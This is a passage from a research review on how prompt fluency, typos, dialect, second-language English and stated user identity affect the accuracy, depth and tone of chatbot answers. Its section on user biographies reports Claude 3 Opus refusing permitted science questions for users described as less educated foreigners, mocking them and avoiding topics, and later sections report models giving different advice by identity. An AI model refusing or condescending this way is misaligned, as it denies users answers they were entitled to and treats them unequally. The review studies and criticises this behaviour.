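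In five deployed chatbots, the ratio for informal style was at most 0.053. British spelling carried over more, with ratios of 0.089 to 0.207. In the open model OLMo-2-7B, the ratio for informal style fell from 0.413 in the base model, prompted in a chat format, to 0.009 after preference training. Formal requests still had an effect, with a ratio of 0.141.

Somebody who types casually will mostly get an answer in standard English, while somebody who writes formally may get a slightly more formal one. Rules generated the casual versions, and real casual writing may contain more or fewer informal features, so these ratios could differ for actual users. Still, this is the most direct evidence on register, and it gives little support to the idea that today's chatbots talk like their users. The other studies found heavy copying, but mostly of words, particularly nouns and names.

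### Style scores and correct answers

We can infer very little about an answer's quality from its score on any of these measures. A high score for length can even be a bad sign. If a 20-word question needs a 200-word explanation, an answer that gives the full explanation scores 0.18, while one that stops after 20 words scores 1.

One experiment measured ability as well as style. Kou and colleagues retrained a small model, OLMo-2-1B, to match the density of dialect features in users' requests. Its convergence on features it had not been trained on rose from 0.002 to 0.176. It scored 60.6% on a standard set of school maths problems, against 60.5% for a control model. Those problems are in ordinary English, so the result shows that the model kept its ability, but not whether it used all of that ability when answering in dialect. Researchers would need to score the content of answers to find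 out whether models also pick up weak organisation or a narrow vocabulary from a prompt, and whether imitation can make an answer worse.

A casual reply can be correct. If somebody types "why's the sky blue lol" and the model answers "air scatters blue light way more than red, so it comes at you from all over the sky", the reply copies the user's tone and gets the physics right. A polished paragraph claiming that the sky is blue because it reflects the ocean would be wrong, even though it copies the user's tone less.

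## Typos, fluency and formality

People call a prompt badly written when it has spelling mistakes, broken grammar, a muddled order or too little detail. These faults don't always occur together, so a user who wants a better answer needs to know which ones are worth fixing. The prompt "recomend a book abuot roman roads" is clear despite its two misspellings, and it gives the model much more information than "Recommend a book".

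### Five parts of fluency

*Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) introduces FABLE, a dataset built to separate these faults. It is based on a marking scheme for essays by learners of English, which scores content, organisation, vocabulary, language use (grammar and sentence construction) and mechanics (spelling, punctuation and capital letters) from 1 to 4 each.

The researchers took real Chinese chatbot requests and had a language model translate them into English at specified levels of each part. One version might combine a rich vocabulary with terrible spelling. This produced 190,911 English prompts, all for writing tasks such as emails, summaries and stories. One prompt at the lowest level begins "Your foreign friend want to introduce Chinese food to classmate", while a more fluent version begins "Your foreign friend is going to introduce Chinese cuisine to classmates".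 Both are requests for the same email of about 120 words.

Then 34 open models answered the same sample of 5,000 prompts, and one of them, Qwen3.8-27B, graded every answer from 1 to 5, including its own. For grading, it received a clean translation of the original request instead of the prompt that the models had answered, so it couldn't mark an answer down just because the prompt was misspelt.

Mistakes in the prompts had little effect on the number of spelling and grammar mistakes in the answers, but weak content, organisation and vocabulary tended to carry over. Someone who asks for an email in halting English will probably get one that is spelled correctly but may be less developed and use a narrower vocabulary. The evidence for this carry-over is thinner because it comes from only three models, none of them among the 34. In the same analysis, prompts with better grammar and mechanics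 got answers with lower marks, which copying can't explain.

### What a point of fluency is worth

Zhou and colleagues estimated the effect on overall quality with a linear regression:

Q = α + β₁·C + β₂·V + β₃·L + β₄·M + β₅·log₁₀ S + other terms.

Q is the answer's grade. C, V, L and M are the prompt's marks for content, vocabulary, language use and mechanics, and S is the size of the model that answered. The other terms control for the model's family and the lengths of the prompt and the answer. Each β is the change in grade associated with a one-point increase in its measure, with the other terms held constant. The researchers left out organisation because its marks overlapped too much with the others.

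One extra point of fluency added 0.04 to 0.14 points of quality, depending on the measure. Content and mechanics had larger effects than vocabulary and language use. Making the model ten times larger added about 0.21 points, so the largest fluency effect matches making the model 4.6 times larger, and the smallest matches making it 1.5 times larger. If a prompt improved by one point on all four measures, the gains would total 0.26 to 0.46 points.

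But lowering the "content" level can also remove information from the request. The instructions to the translating model described ideas at the lowest level as "vague, off-topic, or insufficient to evaluate". A human writer would also do worse with a vaguer request. The judge graded every answer against the full request, so an answer could lose marks for missing details the model never received. People who checked 100 of the translations rated them 4.13 out of 5 on average for keeping the original meaning. Most of the meaning therefore survived, but a few lost details could explain part of an effect this small.

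The regression also compares different requests. A detailed request for a cover letter may get a better answer than a one-line request for a story for reasons unrelated to fluency. Zhou and colleagues therefore ran a second analysis on pairs of similar requests translated at different levels, again with only three models. Content, vocabulary and mechanics still helped. Organisation had almost no effect, and better grammar now went with worse answers.

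Correcting a prompt's mechanics, such as its spelling, helped in both analyses even though it adds no new information. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that surface mistakes matter less than vocabulary and organisation. The model doesn't repeat surface mistakes in its answer, but they may still make the answer worse.

The grades are imprecise. The judge's scores correlated at 0.55 with the average of two human graders' scores. Random grading errors would add noise to the results without creating a trend, but a bias toward elaborate answers could create one. But the regression may understate the effect, because it holds answer length constant. If a poor prompt leads to a short, thin answer, the estimate leaves out some of the loss in quality.

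### Formal wording and concrete advice

FABLE changes both what a prompt contains and how it is written. *Disentangling Writing-Style Bias in LLMs* tries to hold the facts constant while varying the writing's complexity, typos, and confusions between real words, such as "then" for "than".

The measure of complexity is the Flesch–Kincaid grade, which estimates the American school grade needed to read a text:

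grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59.

Longer sentences and longer words both raise a text's reading level. The researchers wrote ten requests for advice on graduate school, each with fixed grades, test scores and experience, and had a model rewrite them at other reading levels. The simplest version of one begins "I want to get a master's degree in computer science". The most formal begins "I find myself contemplating the pursuit of a master's degree in computer science". A second model checked that each rewrite kept the same facts and question.

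The prompts combined four levels of complexity, three of word confusion and four of typos, making 48 combinations. With ten subjects and three ways of framing the request, there were 1,440 prompts. Four small commercial models from 2026 (GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Mistral Small) answered each prompt three times, giving 17,275 usable replies. A program counted the schools named in each reply, and a judge that saw the reply but not the prompt rated how specific and how encouraging the reply was.

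After adjustment for prompt length, replies to the most formal prompts listed 1.3 fewer schools than replies to the simplest prompts and scored 0.43 points lower for specificity on a five-point scale. They were also about 24 words longer. The researchers call this combination of more words and fewer recommendations "bureaucratic hedging". The schools that remained were slightly more prestigious, so scoring the advice by prestige alone would have shown an improvement.

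### How prompt length reverses a result

Without the adjustment, formal prompts got answers that listed more schools. Prompts at the three simpler levels averaged 115 to 118 words, but those at the most formal level averaged 162, because the rewriting model reached the higher grade partly by adding words. A longer prompt may get a longer list regardless of its style.

The relation between the two estimates is

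unadjusted effect = effect at fixed length + effect of the extra length.

Each step up in complexity goes with 0.28 more schools, which the adjustment splits into −0.44 for complexity itself and +0.72 for prompt length. Prompts grew by about 14 words per step on average across the four levels, so the adjustment implies roughly one more school for every 20 extra words.

That figure may be unreliable because the regression doesn't control for the applicant's subject or how the request was framed. If prompts about law tended to be longer than prompts about fine arts, and models also named more law schools, the adjustment would attribute a difference between subjects to prompt length.

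The adjusted estimate applies to a formal prompt that is no longer than a plain one. But people who write "I find myself contemplating the pursuit of" instead of "I want" use more words, so the unadjusted estimate is closer to what they would experience. Only Mistral Small named fewer schools by both estimates. GPT-5.4 Mini named 1.17 more schools per step before the adjustment and showed no clear change after it.

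The loss of specificity is more dependable because it appears with or without the adjustment, but its size depends on the adjustment. The unadjusted loss over the full range is only about 0.11 points. No human graders checked the judge's ratings.

Some differences in content also passed the check. The most formal version of the computer science request asks how each school's research strengths and institutional priorities would affect the applicant's chances, while the simpler versions mention only research strengths. A model that has to discuss another factor may well give less space to listing schools.

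### Formality and correct answers

The researchers also rewrote questions from three standard tests with known answers. Averaging the four models' published scores gives these percentages of correct answers:

| Test | Grade 4–6 | Grade 7–9 | Grade 10–12 | Grade 13–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems | 97.5 | 98.6 | 96.1 | 97.6 |
| Multiple-choice science | 93.3 | 93.8 | 94.7 | 92.2 |
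| Questions about supplied passages | 73.8 | 74.2 | 73.6 | 73.5 |

The averages differ by less than three points on every test. *Disentangling Writing-Style Bias in LLMs* concludes that moderately complex wording works best. The science scores fit that conclusion, but the maths scores fit it less well, because the best and worst results come from the two middle levels.

Each of the maths and science averages comes from only 100 questions. The models answered them tens of thousands of times, but when a question is badly rewritten, repeated answers to it tend to all be wrong. All four models did worse on maths questions worded at a grade 10–12 level than at a grade 7–9 level, and two or three faulty rewrites would be enough to cause that drop. It is safer to conclude that formal wording has little effect on accuracy than that there is an ideal level of formality.

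A test of ChatInvent, an AI agent that AstraZeneca uses in drug discovery, had a similar result. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, researchers had a model rewrite each of 20 handwritten questions at four levels, from very formal to very informal. Of the resulting 100 questions, including the originals, they used 30 to check the automated judge and scored the answers to the other 70. The most formal questions got the lowest scores on every measure.

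Nine of the 70 runs had failed, though. Five reached the agent's limit of 25 steps, four of them on the same question at different levels of formality. The model provider's content filter blocked the other four failed runs. Without the nine failures, scores for relevance, clarity and staying within scope were perfect or near-perfect at every level. Completeness varied between 0.67 and 0.77, but didn't rise or fall steadily with formality.

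With 9 to 15 questions at each level, one more complete failure could change the average by as much as the gap between 0.67 and 0.77, so the study can't rule out a modest effect. Excluding the runs that the filter blocked might also hide an effect, if the wording influenced which runs were blocked. But the study gives no reason to write more formally to such a system.

Rewriting a prompt can also change individual answers a lot, and in opposite directions. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) varied how certain the writers of medical messages sounded. When a message about stomach pain after a spicy lunch sounded less certain, all five models switched from recommending no further medical resources to recommending some. When a patient with trouble swallowing sounded less certain, four of the five stopped recommending both a visit and further resources. In both cases, most of the physicians in the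 study gave the same recommendation as before.

### Typos

In the graduate-school experiment, the heaviest level of typos affected 20% of the eligible words. One prompt began "I'm intersted in puursing a maaster's degeree". Replies to these prompts were about 27 words shorter than replies to clean prompts and slightly more encouraging, by 0.08 on a five-point scale. Word confusions had a similar but smaller effect. Neither kind of error changed the number of schools or the specificity of the advice, though the shorter replies might have left out useful explanation.

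On the maths problems, going from no typos to the heaviest level lowered accuracy by about 0.6 percentage points. The other two tests showed no clear loss. But *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a much larger loss for a stronger model, GPT-5.4. With extended reasoning on, simulated keyboard errors lowered its accuracy from 90.5% to 75.8%, a loss 1.6 times as large as with reasoning off. Adding filler text hardly affected accuracy.

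Part of this disagreement may come from how the researchers add typos. Changing 10% of characters damages about 41% of five-letter words, far more than changing 10% of words does. The graduate-school study also left numbers and answer options unchanged, so a typo couldn't turn a 3 into an 8.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, tried to make their typos realistic. Their program, MulTypo, replaces letters with their neighbours on each language's keyboard, and swaps adjacent letters only if a typist would type them with different hands. In English, people judged an average of ten of its 15 sentences natural, compared with fewer than five of 15 sentences with more random errors.

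The type of typo makes a large difference. With typos in 70% of words, the small open model Gemma 3 4B solved 38.8% of maths problems when MulTypo generated the typos to resemble ordinary typing mistakes, but only 12% when the typos were more random. Models have probably seen many ordinary typing mistakes in their training data, so tests with arbitrary letter changes are likely to exaggerate the harm from real typos.

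Zhao and colleagues tested a more plausible rate, with typos in 10% of words, and found that the average scores of instruction-tuned models fell by 3.7% to 9.9% of their original values. The models had at most 13 billion parameters, and the tests covered 12 languages. English was among the least affected. On average across the English tests, Gemma models scored 2% higher with typos, OLMo models 3% lower and Qwen models 5.6% lower. In Bengali, the Qwen models scored 17.5% lower. Typos lowered scores more on multi-step maths than on deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and showing the models more worked examples didn't make them more robust.

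In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026), Yu, Xie and colleagues studied errors that French speakers commonly make. Keyboard typos in about 10% of words lowered the accuracy of six open models by between 0.9 and 4 percentage points. Leaving out accents or apostrophes did less harm. When a correct answer became wrong, the model had usually given the second-best option almost the same probability as the best, so a typo is most likely to matter on a question that is hard for the model.

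Spelling can also affect whether a model does what the user asked. *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) added errors to translation prompts and found that spelling errors did the most harm. Clumsy phrases had less effect and sometimes helped. The translations were often no worse, but the models followed the instructions less well. The choice between error-free prompts mattered more than most realistic errors.

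### Second-language English

Learners of English make typos as well as mistakes of grammar and word choice. These mistakes differ from dialect, which has its own consistent grammar. In *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a program to rewrite test questions in the English of beginners with eight different first languages, then added typos with MulTypo.

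On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, ChatGPT-5.2 got these results:

| Version of the questions | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Standard English | 85.7% |
| Standard English with typos in 70% of words | 80.8% |
| Beginner's English, average of eight first languages | 70.4% |
| Beginner's English with typos in 70% of words | 66.0% |

Beginner's English did three times as much damage as an extreme number of typos. To see whether the two problems make each other worse, Liu and colleagues compare the combined loss with the sum of the separate losses:

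δ = (loss from beginner's English + loss from typos) − combined loss.

A positive δ means that the combined loss is smaller than the sum of the separate losses. For ChatGPT-5.2, the figures in the table give δ = 15.3 + 4.9 − 19.7 = 0.5 points, so the losses nearly add up. The paper reports an average δ of 10.8 points for this model on this test, which its published scores don't support. For the much weaker Llama 3 8B, separate losses of 20.6 and 19.1 points produced a combined loss of only 27 points. Typos can't lower the score further on questions that a model already misses because of beginner's English.

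The effects of typos and beginner's English depend on the task. On a test of following exact instructions, ChatGPT-5.2 fell from 78.4% to 64.3% with beginner's English and to 52.9% with typos. A typo in an instruction can obscure a requirement that appears nowhere else in the prompt. In open-ended conversations, where GPT-4o graded the replies, beginner's English and heavy typos together lowered the marks for correctness, depth, helpfulness and clarity by about three-quarters of a point each, from starting marks between 3.5 and 4.4.

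These losses are large, but some of them may come from missing information. A beginner's vocabulary lacks words for many things that a general knowledge test asks about, and the researchers relied on the rewriting program to preserve the meaning. Their four models lost about 19 to 22 points on school maths problems written in beginner's English. Yet the models in *Disentangling Writing-Style Bias in LLMs* solved 97.5% of problems from the same collection when they were written in very simple but correct English.

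That comparison isn't entirely fair, because the second study kept only the 18% of problems whose four rewrites all passed its content check. Still, it suggests that the harm more likely comes from broken grammar, a wrong word or a lost detail than from short sentences and easy words.

### Which features cost accuracy, depth or tone

Missing information and garbled key words reduce accuracy the most. A few ordinary typos in English usually reduce it only a little, but the loss grows with the number of typos, the difficulty of the question and the amount of reasoning it needs. Vague content is the most likely cause of a thin answer, though vagueness has more to do with what the prompt includes than with its style.

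Very formal wording barely affects accuracy. It may make advice a little less specific, but the evidence comes from four small models and one kind of advice. Light spelling mistakes in a request for advice seem to change little beyond the length and warmth of the reply. Someone with only a minute to improve a casual prompt would therefore do better to add a missing fact and correct the names, numbers and instructions than to make it sound formal.

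## Apparent education, dialect and identity

Bad spelling can make a question harder to understand and can also suggest that the writer has little education. Rewriting the question doesn't easily separate these effects. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026) kept the question the same and told the model about the person asking it. They first posted the paper in 2024, before its publication at the AI conference AAAI.

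### A biography before the question

The researchers used 1,000 multiple-choice science exam questions from SciQ and 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions. They put a short first-person biography before each question. GPT-4 wrote most of the biographies after being told to portray someone "very educated" or "very uneducated", and in some cases someone who also "speaks poor English". As a control, the models answered the same questions with no biography.

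Four of the biographies formed two pairs, one American and one Iranian. Within each pair the hobbies and other details were the same, and only the education differed. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Model | Questions | No biography | US, educated | Iran, educated | US, less educated | Iran, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Science | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.0 | 96.2 | 95.4 |
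| GPT-4 | Misconceptions | 81.0 | 79.9 | 80.4 | 79.1 | 80.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Science | 95.6 | 94.1 | 94.8 | 91.7 | 69.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Misconceptions | 78.2 | 76.5 | 77.4 | 74.1 | 66.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | Science | 88.7 | 67.4 | 77.0 | 74.3 | 66.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | Misconceptions | 44.1 | 48.5 | 48.4 | 45.7 | 50.1 |

Claude 3 Opus's science score fell 26 percentage points when the user appeared to be a less educated Iranian, but only 4 points for a less educated American and 1 point for an educated Iranian. GPT-4 stayed within two points of its usual score for all users.

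Llama 3's results are harder to interpret. Its science score fell with every biography, and fell further for the educated American than for the less educated one. It did better on the misconception questions with a biography than without one. Including a biography seems to have mattered more than the education it described.

The researchers also adapted real biographies of PhD students from university websites, changing the names and countries. GPT-4 and Llama 3 scored about as well with these biographies as without one. Claude lost 3 to 4 points on the science questions for the Iranian students, but gained 3 to 4 points on the misconception questions for the Chinese students. When the biographies described less educated versions of the same people, all three models did worse on science. GPT-4 lost 2 to 3 points and Llama 3 lost 12 to 15. Claude lost 3 to 4 points for Americans and 11 to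 16 for Iranians and Chinese.

All three models also did worse on the misconception questions when the biography described a non-native English speaker, and the drop was largest for users described as both non-native speakers and less educated.

### Refusals and condescension

Claude refused to choose an answer for less educated foreign users 10.9% of the time, compared with 3.6% when the prompt included no user biography. The rate for less educated Americans was 3.0%, so less education alone did not increase refusals. GPT-4 and Llama 3 refused less than 2% of questions from each group.

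A refusal counts as a failure in the accuracy scores. Claude's accuracy fell by an average of about 11 points over the five less educated foreign biographies with published scores, and its extra refusals come to about 7 points. Much of the loss may therefore come from refusals rather than wrong answers. The user doesn't get the information in either case, but a refusal doesn't mislead them.

Some refusals cited the user's background. In one, from the 2024 version by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, Claude called the terminology "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village" and said it didn't want to guess and mislead the user. In many such cases, Claude answered the same question correctly for an educated user or when given no biography. It also avoided particular topics for less educated users from Iran or Russia, including nuclear power, anatomy, women's health, Judaism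 and the 9/11 attacks.

The researchers read the refusals and judged 43.7% of Claude's responses to less educated users to be condescending, patronising or mocking, compared with less than 1% for educated users. One response began "Well shucks, them's some mighty big scientific words you're throwin' around there!"

Another response contained the stage direction "*speaks in simple, broken English*", which suggests a different explanation, that Claude may sometimes have been playing the villager. The prompt didn't make clear whether the biography described the user or a character for Claude to play. Role-play would explain the mock accents and perhaps some wrong answers, because an actor playing an uneducated villager might get a science question wrong on purpose. It wouldn't explain the refusals that addressed the villager as "you".

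### Does a biography stand in for someone's writing?

Few people write a paragraph about their schooling before asking a science question. Poole-Dayan and colleagues defend testing models with such introductions partly by pointing to ChatGPT's memory, which stores personal details and uses them in later conversations. A stored note that the user left school at 14 is quite similar to one of these introductions. The researchers also argue that models can infer the same traits from a user's writing, so the same losses in answer quality should appear when users don't state those traits.

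That second step is weaker. Holmov and colleagues found that models seem to represent a trait differently when the user states it than when the model has to infer it. The cues in ordinary writing, such as a few typos, are also much fainter than the words "very uneducated".

The biographies may also be caricatures, which the 2024 version warns "may exaggerate results". The later version finds no systematic difference between the human-written biographies and the generated ones. But the choice made a large difference for Llama 3, which scored 67% on science with the generated biography of an educated American and 89 to 90% with the human-written ones.

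One advantage of using biographies instead of natural writing is that the question stays in Standard English, so the model can't lose accuracy by misreading garbled wording. The tests of beginners' English by Liu and colleagues don't separate that kind of loss from loss caused by the model treating the writer as less capable. The biography results are best treated as evidence about profiles and stored memories. They show that a description of the user can lower accuracy, but not how often a user's own style does.

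The three models are also old. They came out in early 2024, although MIT News still called them "state-of-the-art" in February 2026. Later studies have used the method for other purposes. *Safer for Whom?* (2026), for example, puts biographies before real questions from an eating disorder forum, varying body size, gender and race. Two other studies found no refusals. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) gave GPT-4 and a Llama model requests for career advice from users with different stated identities. *How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?* (2026) collected 450 answers to 50 questions, with and without a statement of the user's identity. The lack of refusals is encouraging, but requests for advice can't show whether newer models still get more science questions wrong for some users.

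### African American English

Dialect is a cue that people do give in their own writing. *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (Lin, Mao and colleagues, 2024) introduces ReDial, a collection of 1,216 questions from standard tests of programming, maths, logic and planning that 13 hired speakers of African American English rewrote in their dialect. Speakers with a background in computer science rewrote the programming questions. Other speakers checked that the results sounded natural, and people who didn't speak the dialect checked that the numbers and conditions were unchanged.

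These are the percentages of correct answers when the models received only the question:

| Model | Standard English | African American English |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 89.2 | 86.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5 | 81.0 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2 | 71.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.3 | 59.9 |
| Average of all 13 models | 59.7 | 52.9 |

The drop was statistically significant for every model except the small Llama 3 8B. Four-fifths of GPT-4o's 11.6-point loss came from the planning questions, which make up a fifth of the collection and ask how long a set of tasks takes when some of them can overlap. Its score on these questions fell from 78% to 31%. When the researchers told GPT-4o to think step by step, its total loss shrank to 4.3 points.

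Among the strong models, o1-preview had the smallest loss, but that loss was still significant. It was an early model that OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering. Current frontier models do much more of this, so they may well lose less than the models Lin and colleagues tested in late 2024.

### Why dialect lowers accuracy

One possible reason is that models have seen less of the dialect and find it harder to read. Researchers measure this with *perplexity*, which is higher when a text surprises the model more:

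perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)).

Here N is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model gave each token based on the tokens before it. A perplexity of 10 means that, on average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. For Llama 3.1 70B, perplexity was 9.4 on the Standard English questions and 17.5 on the African American English ones.

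To test whether unfamiliar text explained the drop, Lin and colleagues added typos and other random changes to the Standard English questions until they were at least as unpredictable as the dialect versions. The changes lowered the scores of the two larger models in this test, but these models still did better on the altered Standard English than on the dialect, so unfamiliar text couldn't explain the whole drop.

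The researchers then used rules to insert grammatical features of African American English into the Standard English questions. Scores fell further as they inserted more features, but even the versions with the most features lowered scores less than the human rewrites did. Some of the remaining difficulty seems to come from whole phrases that the rules don't cover, such as when one rewriter turned "encode the answer" into "wrap it up". GPT-4o tended to do worse on questions with more of these distinctive words and phrases, but the correlation was modest (−0.32).

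A person who rewrites a question freely can make it more natural but less exact, and a check on the numbers and conditions might not catch that. For example, "wrap it up" is less precise than "encode the answer" in any dialect. Some of GPT-4o's errors seem to come from this loss of precision. It read "you gon' write a python function", followed by the function's name, as a general statement and didn't give the function that name. A human programmer would probably have understood, but the original instruction was easier to follow.

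Lin and colleagues also told models to rephrase each question in Standard English before answering. Scores improved, but not to the level of the original questions. The answers also used more tokens, so a speaker of the dialect could pay more for a worse answer.

### Accuracy and explanations

Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, looked at models' explanations as well as their answers. They had a language model convert 2,850 general knowledge questions and 1,333 logic questions into African American English, using 11 features of the dialect's grammar. Seven models then answered both versions.

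All seven models did worse on the dialect in every category. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell from 82% to 75% in science and maths, from 85% to 71% in social science, and from 80% to 69% in the humanities. It lost only two points on the logic questions.

The conversion probably caused some of this loss. When the researchers translated the questions back, they found 93.7% equivalence in meaning, so changed words may have spoiled some questions. But the conversion can't have caused all of it, because better instructions recovered much of the loss without changing the questions. A combination of prompts, which included asking GPT-4 to answer as an expert teacher and to recognise the dialect, raised its score on the dialect from 71.8% to 78.8%, and the gap between the dialects narrowed from 10.7 points to 4.8. GPT-4 must already have had enough information to answer those extra questions correctly.

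Explanations for the dialect questions were easier to read. GPT-4's score rose from 40.5 to 48.5 on the Flesch Reading Ease scale, which uses the same counts as the Flesch–Kincaid grade but gives simpler text higher scores. Cutting one syllable from every ten words, or eight words from every sentence, would have about the same effect. Other models' scores rose by 5 to 11 points. The explanations were about as long as before, but contained more friendly and positive words and fewer expressions of certainty.

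Zhou, Wan and colleagues suspect that the models oversimplify their explanations. Their accuracy results show a loss of quality, but their readability results don't, because a simpler explanation can contain just as much information. Detecting a loss of depth would require checking whether the explanations left out steps or reasons.

### Different advice

A model can also give two groups different advice without being clearly wrong for either. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) added the same new question to the end of each of the real conversations between people and chatbots that Neplenbroek and colleagues later used. The questions asked whether to see a doctor about a symptom, what the user's legal rights were, whether the user qualified for a US government benefit, whether a politically charged claim was true, and what starting salary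 to ask for. A doctor had checked that the right advice on each symptom didn't depend on the patient's identity. Two open models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B, answered with yes, no or a number.

In some of the five areas, the models answered more than half the questions differently for Black and white users, or for women and men. Both models were less likely to tell women that they qualified for benefits. They were less likely to tell older people to see a doctor, and more likely to give them politically conservative answers. They were more likely to tell most non-white groups than white users to see a doctor, and they told those groups to ask for lower salaries.

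"Differently" here means that the difference was statistically significant, which even a very small difference can be with thousands of conversations. The largest salary gap between ethnic groups or genders was just over $400. For the yes-or-no questions, Kearney and colleagues report average effects in log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of a given answer. Most of their published effects for gender and ethnicity are smaller than about 0.1, and an effect of 0.1 would move a probability from 50% to 52.5%. The effects on individual questions may be larger than these averages. But the researchers chose the medical and legal questions on which each model was least certain, and the answers to such questions are the easiest to shift.

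The study compared answers between groups but didn't check whether they were correct. A difference in answers to a factual question can still be a difference in accuracy. If the correct answer is yes and the model is less likely to say yes to women, it is less accurate for women on that question. Over many questions, though, these differences in accuracy might favour each group about equally often.

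The title also goes further than the design supports. Every user asked the new question in the same words, and only the earlier conversation differed. That conversation contained the user's style, but also their topics and opinions, and sometimes an explicit statement of who they were. Neplenbroek and colleagues found that topic predicted the advice better than the user's traits did, so the effect attributed to "the way you talk" may largely come from what users talked about.

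A follow-up to the August 2026 experiment on individual cues tested newer models (GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5). In stories, they gave a character called José an income of about $42,000 and one called Wei about $111,000. But when users with these names asked for help with a budget, the models assumed the same income for both. When a message described chest symptoms, the models gave the same advice to get the symptoms checked, whichever of six names was on it.

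In one test, one user mentioned Aspen and boarding school, while another mentioned double shifts and a cold apartment. Both then asked Gemini the same salary question. It recommended nearly the same salary to each, $147,500 to the first and $145,000 to the second, even though it later estimated the first user's income at $800,000 or more and the second's at about $85,000.

The same models did tailor their recommendations for books and travel. They recommended more romance novels when a request included a greeting and an emoji, and more science fiction and thrillers when it was blunt. The follow-up used only a few prompts and didn't test accuracy, so it can't rule out smaller differences in serious advice. But it suggests that newer models can detect a user's likely background without it affecting every answer.

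### Different tone

Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, studied wording that earlier research associates with women or men. They took 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters, and had GPT-4 rewrite each in two ways. The women-associated version had more hedges, such as "maybe", more questions like "isn't it?", more expressive adjectives, and "we" in place of "I". The men-associated version was more direct. Four models, all old or small by 2026 standards, then wrote the documents.

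Replies to the women-associated wording were generally easier to read and less formal, and these differences were consistent but small. When the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-4 and added names, the job applications had a reading level of about grade 13.3 for the women-associated wording and 13.7 for the men-associated wording. Only GPT-4's emails were clearly shorter in the main experiment, and no document type was clearly shorter in the repeat, although the abstract describes the replies as shorter.

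Some of the difference may come from text outside the documents. The reply to "Let's compose an email together" opened with "I'd be happy to help" and an offer to begin with a basic structure before giving the email. That opening would make the whole reply less formal even if the email were identical.

Human readers also found the women-associated rewrites less realistic, rating them 3.35 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.33 for the men-associated rewrites and 4.37 for real prompts. In one rewrite, a student's statement that they had done most of their homework correctly became "I sort of did most of my homework correctly, I believe", which both softens the student's complaint and casts doubt on it.

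Van Koevering and Field suggest that the models may use this wording as a proxy for gender. But when they told the models to sign each document with a typically male or female name, the name had no effect on any measure. If the models wrote plainer documents because they inferred that the user was a woman, a woman's name should have had some effect. The name may have been a weak cue, since a probe on a small Llama model distinguished the two kinds of wording 99% of the time but the names only 72%. Still, the simpler explanation is that the models responded to the hedges and the "we".

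A plainer email isn't necessarily worse, so it is more useful to test how the documents come across to a reader who hasn't seen the prompt. In a small trial, GPT-4 compared 105 pairs of job applications and resignation letters and judged which writer seemed more competent. It rated 67 pairs as ties, the men-associated version higher in 25 and the women-associated version higher in 11. The difference would matter to a job applicant if human readers judged the documents the same way, but nobody has tested this.

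Stated identities can affect tone in similar ways. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* found that the warmth, politeness and hedging of career advice varied with the stated identity, differences that a measure of refusals or length would have missed. The average length of the answers stayed between about 145 and 155 words across identities.

### When tailoring is legitimate

A model has good reason to take some account of who is asking. Someone who says they are short of money probably wants cheaper restaurants. If a teenager asks about trouble at home and mentions being gay, an answer that ignores this could miss the problem. *How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?* found that models brought identity into their explanations when users said they were LGBTQIA+, but not when users said they were straight. Whether this helped would depend on whether identity was relevant to the question.

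A reasonable guess about what someone can afford can also narrow the choices a model recommends to them. In *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities* (2026), users with higher incomes got suggestions for venues that were more expensive, but also farther away, less crowded and more mixed in their customers' incomes. The researchers accept that pricier places may suit richer users, but attribute the other differences partly to assumptions about what kind of person the user is.

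Income is an even worse guide to what a student can understand. *Compounding Disadvantage* (2026) gave four models profiles of Indian and American students and asked for explanations of maths and science problems. All four wrote more complex explanations for students from richer families. On one set of problems, GPT-4o mini's explanations for rich Indian students were 0.43 school grade levels more complex than those for poor ones. This difference is small, and simpler writing may even be clearer, but a family's income is not a good reason to change how complex an explanation is. A student's last answer would be much better evidence of what they need.

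The case for tailoring fails when it changes the answer to a factual question that has nothing to do with the asker. If s is such a question, and t₁ and t₂ are two sets of user traits, a fair model should satisfy

P(correct | s, t₁) = P(correct | s, t₂).

This condition allows the model to explain the answer differently to each person, and it applies only to traits that are irrelevant to the question. Age can matter to a medical question, and income to a question about benefits, but gender doesn't affect eligibility for a benefit that has no gender rule.

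The science questions in the biography experiment are a clear case, because the models only had to choose an option. There was nothing to simplify, and the correct option was the same for a villager and a professor. A few TruthfulQA questions, such as how the sun and stars came to exist, are more debatable because some people would want an answer that respects their beliefs. Claude's stated reason for refusing, that it might mislead the user, doesn't justify its refusals either, because a model's uncertainty about an answer should be the same when a professor asks.

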